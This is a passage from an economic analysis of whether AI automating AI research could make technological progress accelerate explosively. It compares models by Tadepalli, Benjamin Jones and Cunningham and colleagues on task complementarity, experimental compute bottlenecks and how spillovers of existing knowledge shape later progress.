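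| Efficiency | AI labour from a given amount of computing power | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Capability | The research ceiling set by human-only tasks | 3.45 | 0.60–8.22 |

Capability has a higher return because removing a bottleneck is very valuable when bottlenecks are strict. At an elasticity of 0.61, halving the share of tasks that need people raises the ceiling on research almost sixfold. Tadepalli estimated how fast this share shrinks from the distribution of task lengths and the length of software tasks that AI can complete, which the evaluation organisation METR measures. Each doubling of the length that AI can complete automates about 60 percent of the remaining human work.

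Both conditions hold in 49 percent of Tadepalli's simulations, which vary the inputs across the range of published evidence. Tadepalli stresses that this figure is not the probability of an explosion. The result depends most on how fast AI becomes more efficient, which alone accounts for 45 percent of the uncertainty.

The form of the spillover makes no difference to these results, even though tasks are complements. Human and AI labour both supply thought, so in Growiec's terms the research function contains only software. With constant returns to scale, a spillover that augments all the software is the same as a neutral one. The two forms can differ only if something other than thinking limits research.

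Tadepalli deliberately leaves out the computing power used for experiments and training. If we add a fixed amount of experimental computing power as another complement, growth can explode under the neutral form only if that form's exponent, 1 − β, is above 1. But β is positive in this model, so the explosion disappears in every simulation, under both forms, unless better algorithms also reduce the computing power that experiments need. The figure of 49 percent therefore describes the case where AI labour can replace people and computing power for experiments never runs short.

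In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), Benjamin Jones (not Charles Jones, after whom the Jones exponent is named) is more pessimistic about research in general. His equation again has a neutral spillover in front. He models research as many complementary tasks, some for people and some for machines, and includes microscopes and particle accelerators as well as AI.

Suppose the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5 and machines account for a third of research spending. If these machines became infinitely productive, research would speed up only 2.25-fold. If AI did half of the machine tasks and only AI became infinitely productive, the speed-up would be 1.44-fold. Automating human tasks has a much larger effect. With infinitely productive machines, automating a quarter of the human tasks raises the speed-up to 4-fold, and automating 90 percent of them raises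 it to 225-fold.

Benjamin Jones supports the low elasticity with estimates for hundreds of scientific and technological fields, where the typical value is about 0.5. These estimates come from differences between the people in research teams, so applying them to machines requires an assumption. A second argument is about computers, which can do in a minute regression calculations that would take an economist a lifetime by hand. Economists have not come to understand the economy millions of times faster, so other tasks must have held them back.

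The gap between Forethought's figures and Benjamin Jones's low ones overstates their disagreement. Forethought asks what happens after AI has taken over every research task, whereas Jones gets his low figures by assuming that people still do most of them. Jones also expects enormous gains in fields where almost all tasks are cognitive, such as software design.

AI research is not such a field if it depends on experiments. Suppose that computing power accounts for two thirds of research spending, close to the exponent in Ho and Whitfill's calculation, and that the elasticity is 0.5. With a fixed stock of computers, unlimited thinking would then speed up research only 1.5-fold. If the company could buy more computers with the wages it saves, the speed-up would be 2.25-fold.

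These multiples describe the speed-up at the moment when AI improves. The neutral and software-only forms give the same multiples because the knowledge stock has not yet changed, but the spillover determines how the technology develops afterwards. In Benjamin Jones's equation, a permanent 2.25-fold increase in research effort eventually makes the technology better than it would otherwise have been, by a factor of 5.1 if the neutral exponent is 0.5 but only 1.7 if it is −0.5.

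### What the current speed-up can reveal

Cunningham and colleagues compare the feedback with recent data from AI companies. They combine people, AI researchers and experimental computing power into a single measure of research effort. This "essentially assumes" that all three interact with existing progress in the same way, which is the neutral assumption. They adopt it to use data on human research to predict the effect of AI research.

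Progress in their model keeps accelerating without more people or computers if the product of three numbers is above 1:

- The return to research, which they put at 1, since both algorithm quality and research effort have roughly tripled each year.
- The response of AI capabilities to better algorithms, which they put at 6.5. They measure capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks.
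- The response of research effort to better AI, for which they have almost no direct evidence.

Since 1/6.5 is about 0.15, the condition holds if one more point on the index raises research effort by at least 15 percent. Anthropic's models gained 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's staff estimated in a survey that AI had made them about four times as productive. If we attribute the whole increase to those 16 points, each point raised productivity by about 9 percent, which is below the 15 percent threshold.

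Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is too high, so the true response was probably lower still. But they also expect the response to be rising. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing power devoted to AI coding grew 100-fold in the six months before July 2026. An average over more than a year can hide a recent increase, so the calculation does not rule out an acceleration soon.

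It also provides no evidence for the neutral form that it assumes, because a survey of productivity measures how much AI adds to research with the algorithms and computers of the time. Both forms can imply the same figure and still predict different yields from a given experiment once algorithms are much better.

The return to research does not settle the matter either, because it combines the spillover with duplication. In the neutral model, it equals λ/(1−θ). A return of 1 could mean that there is no duplication and that θ = 0, in which case the two forms are identical. It could also mean that λ and θ are both 0.5. In that second case, with abundant AI labour and a fixed stock of computers, algorithm quality would grow with the square of time under the neutral form and linearly under the software-only form.

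Growth in computing power also makes the two forms hard to tell apart. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold each year. Progress could therefore stay steady or even accelerate under the software-only form, because companies keep adding hardware that research would otherwise lack. A slowdown would be just as ambiguous, since harder problems, scarce data or a shortage of human judgement could cause it.

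Companies could learn more by running their own experiments. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power, and add that AI labour would be a cheaper substitute for human labour in the trial. One trial would show how well AI labour can replace experiments. Repeating it with better algorithms, the same computing power and abundant AI labour would distinguish the two forms by showing whether results per unit of hardware keep rising.
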